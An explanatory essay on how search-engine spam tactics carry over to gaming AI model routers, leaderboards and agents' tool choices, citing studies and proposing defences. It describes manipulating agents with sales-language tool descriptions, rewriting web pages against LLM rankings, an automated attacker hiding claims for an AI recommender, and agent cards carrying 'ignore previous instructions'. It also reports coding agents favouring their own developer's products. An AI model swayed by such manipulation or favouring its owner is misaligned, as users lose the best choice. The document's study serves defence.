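# Lessons from search engine optimization for AI model selection: how developers may tune models to be chosen, and how to keep the choice honest

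## How web pages and AI models get ranked and chosen

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of changing a website so that search engines rank it higher, either by improving the site or by gaming the ranking. Site owners adopted it because pages near the top of the results get more visitors. AI models are now in a similar position, because software often decides which model answers a request. A system that makes or strongly influences this decision is a selector. The choice affects the income of developers, which train models, and providers, which run models and sell access to them. Some companies do both.

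### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google's guide to its search engine describes search in three stages. In the first, crawling, a program named Googlebot downloads pages. There is no central register of web pages, so Googlebot finds many by following links from pages it already has. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages. Googlebot runs each page's code in a recent version of the Chrome browser, so it gets roughly what a visitor would see.

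Google then indexes the page. Its software analyses the text, images and video, along with labels in the page's code such as the title. It groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent each group and may store the result in a large database. It also collects facts about the page, such as its language, the country it serves and how usable it is.

The last stage starts when somebody types a query. The software searches the index for matching pages and ranks them using hundreds of factors, according to Google. These can include the searcher's location, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Another factor is PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. Google does not accept payment for a higher ranking, and it does not promise to index any given page.

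Every factor on that list is an indirect measure of quality. A search engine cannot cook a recipe to see whether it works, so it measures things that tend to go along with good pages. A signal is anything that a search engine or a selector measures as a stand-in for quality, such as links, votes, test scores or customers' spending.

### Accepted SEO and spam

Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* describes SEO as helping search engines understand a site and helping users decide whether to visit it. It mostly advises site owners to write clear titles, describe images in words, and keep the text readable and up to date. It also advises them to consider the words readers will type, since some people search for "charcuterie" and others for "cheese board". According to the guide, useful content will probably do more for a site than any of its other suggestions. Following this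 advice improves a site's rank and makes its pages better for readers, or at least no worse.

The other way to rise in the rankings is spam, which Google's policies define as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating the search system into featuring content prominently. The definition now covers attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search. Google allows practices that closely resemble many of the banned ones. A site may put text in a tab that opens at a click, but may not hide white text on a white background. Google bans cloaking, which means showing the search engine something different from what users see, but a newspaper may keep its paywall if Google can see everything a subscriber sees. A site may also use generative AI to write pages, but not to mass-produce pages that add nothing for users.

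The technique in each of these pairs is much the same, but the purpose and what the visitor ends up with differ, and purpose is hard to infer from a page's code. *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* says that Google's language systems cannot pick out unhelpful pages from their content alone, because a poor page can contain all the right words. Google instead uses automated systems and human analysts to look for the tactics spammers use. The article describes spam as mimicking the signals of quality without delivering the quality. This is close to a general definition of gaming, which is raising a signal without a matching gain for the person on whose behalf the choice is made.

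### Four kinds of selector

A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by test score, user votes or usage. Buyers consult leaderboards, though they seldom choose a model by rank alone. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. This does not prove that rank brings customers, because good models would rank high and sell well anyway, but developers have reason to act as if it does. They also care about narrower lists. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that a developer gains something from topping any list that matters to it, such as the list of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A developer may therefore enter a model that has no chance of coming first overall.

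A router automatically picks a model for each request. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, published in November 2026, describes one that chooses among more than 40 models in two steps. It first drops every model that cannot serve the request, such as one that cannot process an image the request contains. Then it estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one according to the customer's setting, which can favour quality, cost or a balance of the two. The router makes this estimate before any model has answered, so the quality of its choice depends on how well its signals predict the quality of the answer.

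Automatic modes are routers inside finished products, where the user may see only a menu entry marked "Auto". In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes such modes in the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Cursor charged a fixed price for its mode and kept whatever it saved by using cheaper models, so the company running a selector can have its own stake in which model is chosen.

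The remaining kind is the agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps. The model typically has a list of tools and decides which to call by reading a short written description of each. Some of the tools may be AI models. No human reviews each choice, since a single agent task can, according to Microsoft, involve dozens of model calls, many of them for routine matters such as choosing the next tool.

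### The scale of routing in 2026

Price is the main reason routing has grown. Gergely reports that a state-of-the-art model can easily cost 10 to 20 times as much per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) as a cheap, average one. A company that sends every request to the best model pays top prices even for simple work.

OpenRouter, the largest marketplace of this kind, gives customers access to many companies' models through one connection. In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, offering over 400 models and serving more than 10 million programmers and companies. That averages about a million tokens a day per user, far more than a person could type or read, so much of the traffic presumably comes from programs. On August 19 Stripe, a payments company, announced that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. Stripe described OpenRouter as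 routing requests across more than 80 providers by task complexity, price, speed and reliability. Stripe (2026) announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase.

Neither Stripe nor OpenRouter disclosed the acquisition price. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* put it at more than $8 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $7 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026), so even the lowest figure is more than five times that valuation. Axios also cites a report that Meta is building a rival named Switchboard.

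In late August, Axios found that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open-weight or open-source. OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. OpenRouter serves only part of the market, since many companies buy directly from developers, and its customers are likely to be watching their costs. Still, the chief executive of the routing company Factory told Gergely that open models are probably good enough for around 60% of coding work, measured by spending. He sells a router, so he has an interest in a high number. If it is roughly right, a large share of coding work could go to any of several models, and small differences in a signal could decide which one gets it.

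### How votes become ratings

Some leaderboards rest on paired votes. A user sends one request to two models, reads both answers and votes for the better one. The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a strength *p*, and the chance that model A beats model B is A's share of their combined strength:

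P(A beats B) = *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>)

Leaderboards often print strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A rating *R* on this scale stands for a strength of 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>, and the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 gives 0.64, so A wins about 64% of comparisons. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91%, and a lead of 10 points only about 51%. Only differences count, so adding 500 points to every model would change nothing. To produce the table, a computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so two models' ratings can be compared even if voters never compared those models directly.

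The formula doesn't account for why voters prefer an answer, so a model's rating rises even if the reason has nothing to do with how well the answer serves them.

### Quality, gaming and noise

A simple equation covers search engines and all four kinds of selector. Let *q* be a model's real quality for the user, *g* the points that gaming effort adds, and *n* the noise, such as luck in who happened to vote. The selector sees only the sum, the signal *s*:

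*s* = *q* + *g* + *n*

It picks the model with the highest *s*. Suppose model A has a true quality of 1440 rating points and its developer doesn't game the score. Model B has a true quality of 1400, but its developer has found a trick that adds 60 points to its score without helping users. Luck lowers A's score by 5 points and raises B's by 5.

- Model A: 1440 + 0 − 5 = 1435
- Model B: 1400 + 60 + 5 = 1465

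The selector picks B, which leads by 30 points. But in comparisons without the trick, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A would win about 56% of the time. The loss on each request is modest, but a router that relies on this signal repeats the mistake on every request of the same kind.

Gathering more data reduces the noise, *n*, but not the effect of gaming, *g*, so it can make the gamed model more likely to win. Suppose the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 20 points. Without gaming, B would come out ahead by luck about 8% of the time. With the 60-point trick, it would come out ahead about 76% of the time. Four times as many votes would halve the noise and raise B's chance of winning to about 92%.

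If A's developer copies the trick, A is likely to lead again, but both companies are then spending effort on something that doesn't help users. The pressure to copy such tricks grows as models become more evenly matched. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that the leading group of models has become increasingly crowded, using data from OpenRouter and LM Arena, a leaderboard built on paired votes. In their theoretical model, developers weigh the cost of investment against the share of comparisons they win. It leaves out gaming by assuming that all investment goes into real capability. In a crowded field, however, a few points of *g* can be enough to change which model comes first.

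### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

A signal can stay accurate for years while nobody has a reason to inflate it, but people gain a reason once it determines who gets customers. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates with success at school, so a school could use it to choose students. Parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

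Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change what Jury measures, but does so only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants its decisions to match what Contestant deserved before the change.

Suppose a school should admit families that own at least 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with 51 or more will buy enough to reach it. A school that expects this can set the bar at 149. A family with 100 books will still buy the missing 49, but a family with 99 would need 50, which cost as much as the place is worth, and won't buy them. The school then admits exactly the right families. For cost structures like this one, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient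 method that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. They also tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimate was only roughly right.

The higher bar means that deserving families with between 100 and 148 books have to buy more. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden. A selector that marks every model down for suspected gaming would put a similar burden on a developer that had done none. Google holds back some details of its ranking to limit gaming, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust answer, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

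Some responses to a selection rule are what a selector should want, though the discussion so far treats them all as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by cause and effect. An action is improvement if it raises both the prediction and the true quality being predicted, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. Their example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the rule encourages gaming, because extra contributions raise an applicant's chances without improving their skill.

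Somebody watching the applicants would see the same behaviour in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement is as hard as finding out what causes what. The same difficulty applies to AI models. A developer that trains a model on thousands of programming exercises before a programming test may end up with a better programmer, or only with a model that is good at that test, and a selector cannot tell which from the score alone. Many real cases will be a mixture, such as a model that gains ten points on the test and perhaps three in actual use. In the equation, the three points belong to *q* and the other seven to *g*.

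## Descriptions written to win: keyword stuffing and tool descriptions

Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words their owners put on them. Owners responded by repeating popular search terms far more often than any reader needed, a practice known as keyword stuffing. One convenient place to do this was the keywords meta tag, a line in a page's code where the owner lists the topics the page covers. Search Engine Journal notes that the tag had room for a seemingly unlimited number of keywords. Visitors never saw the tag, so owners could add false keywords without consequence.

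Google (2009) announced that its web ranking did not use the keywords tag, and gave past abuse as the reason. In Google's example, an imaginary site owner named Bob adds the name of Alice's company to his keywords tag, presumably to appear when people search for it. Alice need not worry, because the tag has no effect on ranking. Cutts (2009), of Google's search quality team, added that Google had ignored the tag for years. Google sometimes displayed another owner-written tag, the description, under a search result, but did not use it to rank pages.

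### How agents and routers use descriptions

An AI agent choosing a tool is in much the same position as an early search engine. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to software that other people run. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026), the model sees the name of the server offering the tool, the tool's name, a description, and the parameters, which are the fields the model fills in to use the tool. It never sees the tool's code. The paper's data on 367,174 MCP tools include 169 records named "send_email", so an agent can easily face several tools that do the same job.

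Some routers also use descriptions. vLLM Semantic Router's *Model Selection Overview* lists nine ways to choose a model. One of them, RouterDC, compares the request with a written description of each model using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A developer could try to win more requests by writing a description that includes subjects its model handles badly, much as Bob borrowed the name of Alice's company. This risk is hypothetical, and a company can avoid it by writing its own descriptions of the models it uses.

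### Experiments with edited tool descriptions

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tool's description alone can change an agent's choice. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one tool that could do the job, then added a second tool that worked identically and edited only its description. They tested each model on every pair in both orders, because order strongly affects the choice. When the two descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%.

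The table shows how many times as often two models correctly used the edited tool as the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "the most effective function for this purpose and should be called whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
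| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All six together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Averaged over ten models, a tool with the first edit had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for an identical tool without it. Some edits in the table are legitimate. A usage example, which MCP's own guidance recommends, can help a model call the tool properly, but an unchecked popularity claim doesn't help the user.

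The tools were identical, so users lost nothing when the wording swayed the model, and GPT-4.1 completed about 81% of requests correctly either way. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, went on to test cases where the wrong choice would fail the user. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to pick one of two tools. Wang praised one of them in phrases with no checkable content, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Combining four kinds of praise raised that tool's share of selections by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. On applications Wang had set aside until the analysis was final, the gains were 35 and 31 points.

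Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the region or language the user needed, but it made both more likely to choose one whose numeric limit was too small. Nano's rate of this error rose from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted up to 2 GB. Nano chose the wrong tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Larger models may well do better at such comparisons, but in an earlier exploratory test, all five models Wang tried, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured the tool with sales language.

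When Wang added invented statistics and endorsements to the praise in the exploratory work, the tool's share barely changed (−2 points). A ban on false claims would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

A calculation from Wang's results shows how strong the incentive to add praise is. Suppose two equally good tools each get 50% of the traffic. The full set of praise multiplied the odds of nano picking a tool by about 23, so a maker who adds it moves from odds of 1:1 to 23:1, a share of about 96%. If the rival has already added praise, the maker is down to 4% and gets back to 50% by copying it. Either way the maker gains 46 points, so adding praise is worthwhile unless it costs more than 92% of what an even share is worth, and writing a few phrases costs almost nothing. Once both makers have added praise, they are back at 50% each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side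 does what is best for itself and neither ends up better off.

A tool's parameters also affect whether models choose it. Li and colleagues changed one item at a time across five tasks and five models, and changes to parameters affected the choice most. In an email tool, renaming the field "to" as "recipient_id" cut the tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, and the user had given an email address. When a request included a CC recipient and only one tool could accept one, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. Together with Wang's results on regions and languages, this suggests that models choose well when one tool plainly cannot do the job, and that wording and order matter most when the difference between tools is small or takes some arithmetic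 to see.

Directories of agents have the same weakness. In the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes a "card" describing what it does, and another agent reads the cards to decide where to send work. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes ways to influence this choice by editing a card without changing the agent. Some edits misstate what the agent is for, and some contain commands such as "ignore previous instructions". Others target the automated checkers that vet the cards. The paper's classification of possible attacks is not evidence that they are common.

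### Web pages written for AI answers

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing web pages so that AI answers cite or recommend them. The first paper on it, *GEO* (2023), reported that adding relevant statistics made a page more visible in AI answers. In a test on the AI search engine Perplexity, keyword stuffing scored about 10% worse than leaving the page alone on one measure of visibility, but raised the score on another from 24.7 to 28.1.

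Later tests of general rewriting advice found smaller benefits for site owners. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested methods such as adding statistics or using a more authoritative tone on more than 1,900 queries. Most methods had little effect, and a page's position in the list of sources given to the model mattered far more. Only three of the study's 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, according to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). Gains also shrank as more pages adopted a method, as expected in a prisoner's dilemma.

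Rewriting works much better when somebody tunes the text against a model's rankings. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested product pages published for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six pages for the same product, one original and five rewrites by different methods, with prices within 0.2% of a base price. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six addresses and asked for a ranking. The page rewritten by CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to a model's rankings, came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

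In the earlier equation, nearly all of that advantage is *g*, since the products were the same. The results have two important limits. The AI systems received the pages' addresses, so the test doesn't show that they would have found the pages on their own. CORE had also used some of ChatGPT's own rankings for tuning. Claude, which received the text directly, put CORE's pages last on average and most often ranked the original first, so a trick that works on several models can backfire on another. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that GEO tests allow different amounts of editing, which makes it hard to tell whether a method is better or was just allowed to change more of the text.

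Unsupported claims can also work. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that repeatedly edited a business's web page and checked how an AI recommender responded. In one run, the attacker hid in link titles, which visitors normally see only when they hover over a link, a claim that the business was "ranked #1". The business disappeared from the recommendations when the attacker repeated the claim across many links, then came first after it removed the extra copies. The attacker attributed the disappearance to the model treating the repetition as spam, which may be right, but one run cannot establish it.

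### Which models agents choose

An agent choosing a model often has more information than the model's description, because the agent's training data probably included a good deal about well-known models. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models from seven companies pass parts of a task to one another. They counted how often the work went to the model with the best record on the relevant skill, measured on separate tasks. Agents given only the models' names picked that model 14.2% of the time, slightly above the roughly 10% expected by chance.

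Descriptions that a curator compiled from developers' own claims and public leaderboards lowered the figure to 7.5%. Descriptions based on measured results raised it to 20.8%, or to 29.5% when agents only looked them up during the task and got no summary in advance. Each figure is based on 122 to 339 handovers, and one person compiled the weakest set of descriptions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The quality of the finished work hardly changed, partly because agents seldom passed work on.

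Some agents also favoured models from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though over only 52 handovers. Gemini 3 Flash chose another Google model 1.48 times as often as chance would predict, over 594 handovers. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance would predict.

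The effect can be much stronger inside a finished product. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* covers experiments on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When a task called for adding an AI feature, Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. The researchers then used invented benchmark figures to tell each agent that the rival's software was better. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of runs. When told the same thing outside the product, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's software in only 16% of runs.

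Free Systems traces much of the difference to the text that Claude Code supplies to the model. That text includes a description of a "skill" for working with Anthropic's software, which the model's reasoning cited. The description gives the conditions for using the skill and contains no instruction to prefer Anthropic. This is self-preferencing, in which a selector favours its owner's products, but it need not be deliberate.

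*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tilt towards related companies' services, such as storage and translation. The study compared ten models from companies with ties to such services with three models from companies without them. When writing single pieces of code, six of the ten significantly favoured the related company's services, by up to 18.8 points. In larger projects the gap reached 39.2 points. Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce it. Catal and colleagues caution that intent cannot be inferred from their results.

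A neutral description may not overcome a preference attached to a name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences among named sources sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple instructions often failed to correct this. One answer is to hide the names, as in *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (2026), where a language model chose from a table of 25 models with the names removed. However, hiding names also hides any reputation a good model has earned.

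### Defences and their costs

Google could ignore the keywords tag because it still had the visible page and the links from other sites. An agent that ignored tool descriptions would have little else to base its choice on, so it would have to ignore only the self-praise in them. Telling it to be careful is easy but unreliable. In Wang's exploratory tests, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of one of the five models. A "Sponsored" label worked better, cutting the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five, but somebody has to find out which tools deserve the label.

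Fact-checking helps with only part of the problem. Kong and colleagues used a program to flag descriptions containing numbers that the product's specifications did not support. It flagged all 80 descriptions from a method that adds statistics, but only one of CORE's 80. When they moved flagged pages to the bottom of ChatGPT's rankings, CORE's share of first places rose from 82.5% to 86.3%. Demoting pages with unsupported numbers mainly helped pages that had gained their rank through wording.

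A registry can go further and rewrite every description in a neutral form. Wang replaced prose with fixed fields for capabilities and limits and removed the sales text, and nano's rate of choosing a tool with a sufficient numeric limit rose from 49% to 88%. The rate was already 84% with ordinary prose that contained no praise, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the praise. Somebody must fill in and verify the fields for every tool. Rewriting can also remove useful explanations, and tool makers can influence the choice through parameter names unless the registry standardises those too. Tool makers could still show their own text to people after the choice, much as Google displays description tags without ranking by them.

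Shuffling the list takes almost no effort and addresses a large bias. With identical listings, the two models in Wang's study picked the first tool about 72 points more often than the second. Random order spreads this advantage evenly across the tools over many requests, but each individual choice is still arbitrary, and praise in a description still influences the model. Shuffling also makes an agent's behaviour harder to reproduce and, if the list was sorted by quality, discards that information.

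Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can only help so much, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of how tools have performed in past use, collected by a trusted third party or pooled among agents. Gao and colleagues' results support this suggestion, but good records require a lot of testing. Their card for Claude Opus 4.7 drew on 105 tasks, of which 22 tested long inputs, and the model passed 12 of those. A pass rate of 55% from so few attempts has a standard error of about 11 points, so comparing such rates can easily rank two similar models in the wrong order. Every new model needs the same testing before it has a record. Goodhart's law also applies to these records.

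## PageRank and bought links

One clear advantage of performance records over descriptions is that the tool's maker does not write them. Google's founders used the same advantage in the late 1990s, when they began ranking pages partly by the links they received from other pages. *CS246* (Leskovec and Ghashami, 2023), the slides for a Stanford data mining course, describes the principle as trusting what others say about you over what you say about yourself.

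In one example, a shirt seller wants visitors who are looking for films. He can stuff his page with the word "movie", and a search engine that counts words will treat it as a page about films. If the search engine looks at links instead, the trick fails, because film sites have no reason to link to a shirt shop. He could create 1,000 pages, each with a link to his shop labelled "movie". But nobody else links to those pages, so a search engine that weighs each link by the importance of its source will give them little weight.

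### How PageRank works

PageRank is the score that does this weighing. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give it in a form equivalent to this one:

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* · Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

Here PR(*p*) is the score of page *p*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets the same small starting score, (1 − *d*)/*N*, even if no page links to it.

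The formula also describes a person browsing the web at random. At each step, they follow a random link on the current page with probability *d*, and otherwise jump to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time they spend there. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. Gyöngyi and colleagues used 20 rounds for a map of 31 million sites.

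One link from a high-scoring page can raise a page's score more than several links from minor pages. In a small example network that Leskovec and Ghashami use, one page scores 34.3 out of 100 because of a single link from the top page, while another with several links from minor pages scores only 8.1. This is why PageRank at first seemed very resistant to spam. A site owner can change only a small part of the web, which should have little effect on scores that depend on the whole of it.

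### What a link farm gains

A link farm is a group of pages built to raise the score of one target page. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) calculates how much the target's score can rise. Suppose a spammer owns *M* farm pages. Each has one link, to the target, and the target links back to all of them. The spammer also gets some links to the target from other people's pages, for example by posting in blog comments. Let *x* be the score that reaches the target through these outside links, and *y* the target's total score.

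The target divides its score among the *M* farm pages, so each farm page has a score of:

*dy*/*M* + (1 − *d*)/*N*

Each farm page passes a fraction *d* of this to the target. Multiplying by *d* and by the number of farm pages gives what the whole farm sends:

*d*²*y* + *d*(1 − *d*)*M*/*N*

The target's score is this amount plus *x*, plus its own starting score of (1 − *d*)/*N*, which is small enough to ignore:

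*y* = *x* + *d*²*y* + *d*(1 − *d*)*M*/*N*

Moving *d*²*y* to the left and dividing by 1 − *d*², which equals (1 − *d*)(1 + *d*), gives:

*y* = *x*/(1 − *d*²) + [*d*/(1 + *d*)] · *M*/*N*

With *d* = 0.85, 1 − *d*² is 0.2775, and the result is:

*y* ≈ 3.6*x* + 0.46*M*/*N*

The outside score grows because it circulates. The target passes it to the farm pages, and 72% (0.85²) comes back, then 72% of that, and so on, adding up to about 3.6 times the original amount. The second term comes from the farm pages' own starting scores, which PageRank gives to every page.

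The average page on the web has a score of at most 1/*N*, so a farm of 1,000 pages with no outside links gives its target at least 460 times the average score. If outside links contribute another 100/*N*, the farm amplifies that to 360/*N*, which raises the target's score to 820/*N*. This is still far below the score of a famous film site, so the shirt seller's 1,000 pages would not be enough. But a computer can easily generate more pages, and Leskovec and Ghashami describe farms with millions of them.

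Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. They also show that spammers gain by cooperating. If two owners of 1,000-page farms link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the farm pages, each target's score rises from 460/*N* to about 851/*N*. The farm pages lose the score they got from the targets, but they aren't meant to rank. According to the paper, some alliances of this kind were based on payment.

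### J.C. Penney

A site can buy links on other people's sites instead of building a link farm. For months up to February 2011, the American department store J.C. Penney came first on Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It ranked above Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage". For *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, by David Segal (2011), the New York Times asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist at Blue Fountain Media, to find out why Penney ranked so high.

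Pierce used a public tool that lists the links to a site. He found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "casual dresses" or "little black dress" linked to the main page for dresses on Penney's site. Most of the pages had nothing to do with clothing, and one was on a site about nuclear engineering. Pierce concluded that somebody had paid for thousands of links on hundreds of sites.

The Times sent its evidence to Google. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, confirmed that the links broke the rules. Google had already caught violations involving Penney's site three times, most recently in November 2010. It then demoted the site by hand. On the evening of February 9, Penney fell from 1st to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" within two hours, and from 1st to 68th for "living room furniture". Its average position across 59 searches fell from 1.3 on February 1 to 52 on February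 10.

Penney said it had not authorised or known about the links and was working to have them taken down. It also dismissed its search consultants, SearchDex. The Times did not establish who had paid for the links.

The fall to 52nd reflects the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the links had helped. Penney's average position had already slipped to 4 by February 8, while Google's algorithm was changing but before the manual penalty, and that smaller drop is a better hint of the links' effect. Penney was a large retailer and would have ranked fairly well without any bought links.

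In the farm equation, Penney's links belonged to *x*. They came from sites that other people ran and that had some PageRank of their own, so there was no farm to find. The scheme was discovered only when an outsider with a reason to look noticed that the links didn't match the pages around them.

### TrustRank

Seven years earlier, Gyöngyi and colleagues had proposed TrustRank, a defence that changes only PageRank's starting scores. It rests on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. People check a small set of sites and pick out the good ones, known as seeds. The computer then reruns PageRank, dividing the starting score among the seeds and giving every other site nothing. Those other sites can earn trust only through a chain of links from a seed. Trust shrinks by 15% at each step. It is also divided among all the links on a page, because people presumably take less care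 over each link when they add hundreds.

To choose seeds, Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for sites from which a reader could reach many others, and listed the 25,000 best by this measure. Many were spammers' copies of a well-known web directory, so the team removed every site that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable body such as a government, university or company.

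The researchers tested the method on sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed in August 2003. They divided the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, and inspected 50 sites per group. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second group, which held some of the most prominent sites on the web, were spam. When they regrouped the sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Gyöngyi labelled the sites himself, after watching search company experts at work, so the labels may favour the method. However, labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

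TrustRank removes the second term of the farm equation, since farm pages no longer have a starting score. The first term remains, so any trust that reaches the target through outside links still circulates and grows by a factor of 3.6. Spammers therefore have more reason to get links from respectable sites, by posting on message boards or by paying. They can also build a honey pot, a site that attracts links by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals, and passes its score to spam pages through hidden links.

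The method also disadvantages some honest sites. More than a third of the sites in the AltaVista data had no links from other sites, so they got no trust, whether they were good or bad. This mattered little for the search results because such sites ranked low anyway, but a good new site starts in the same position as a spam site.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a related measure, spam mass, which is the share of a page's PageRank that disappears when only known good pages have a starting score. For the 1,000-page farm above, if all the outside score comes from good pages, the target's PageRank drops from 820/*N* to 360/*N*, a spam mass of 56%. About 95% of the sites they flagged in the AltaVista data were targets of very large link farms. A shop that buys links but has no farm could have a spam mass near zero if the sites selling the links earned their own rank honestly.

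Faghih and colleagues suggest pooling records of tool performance, but these records could face a similar attack. If every agent's report counted equally, a tool maker could run thousands of agents that report success. An operator could count only reports from users it had vetted, but would then learn less about tools that only newcomers use. Customer spending, which some routers follow, is harder to fake in bulk because each fake purchase costs money.

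### From punishing bad links to ignoring them

In January 2005, Google's *Preventing comment spam* introduced "nofollow", a label that a site can attach to a link in its code. Google said links with this label would earn no credit in its rankings. Because the label carried no penalty, a blog could apply it to every link in its comments without harming honest commenters.

Nofollow removed the ranking benefit of comment spam on sites that used it, but spammers kept posting. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) notes that Google eventually closed the comments on its own blog. Posting takes so little effort that spammers have little reason to check first whether a link will count. The label also works only if whoever runs the site adds it, and someone who sells links for their effect on rankings doesn't want to.

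In April 2012 Google began penalizing sites on a large scale with Penguin, an update that lowered the rankings of sites it believed were breaking its rules, including those against keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google (2012) said that the change would affect about 3.1% of English queries enough for a regular user to notice, compared with roughly 3% in German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% in Polish, where spam was more common. For the next major version, Cutts (2013) reported 2.3% of US English queries in *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today*. None of these figures shows how many of the demoted sites were spam.

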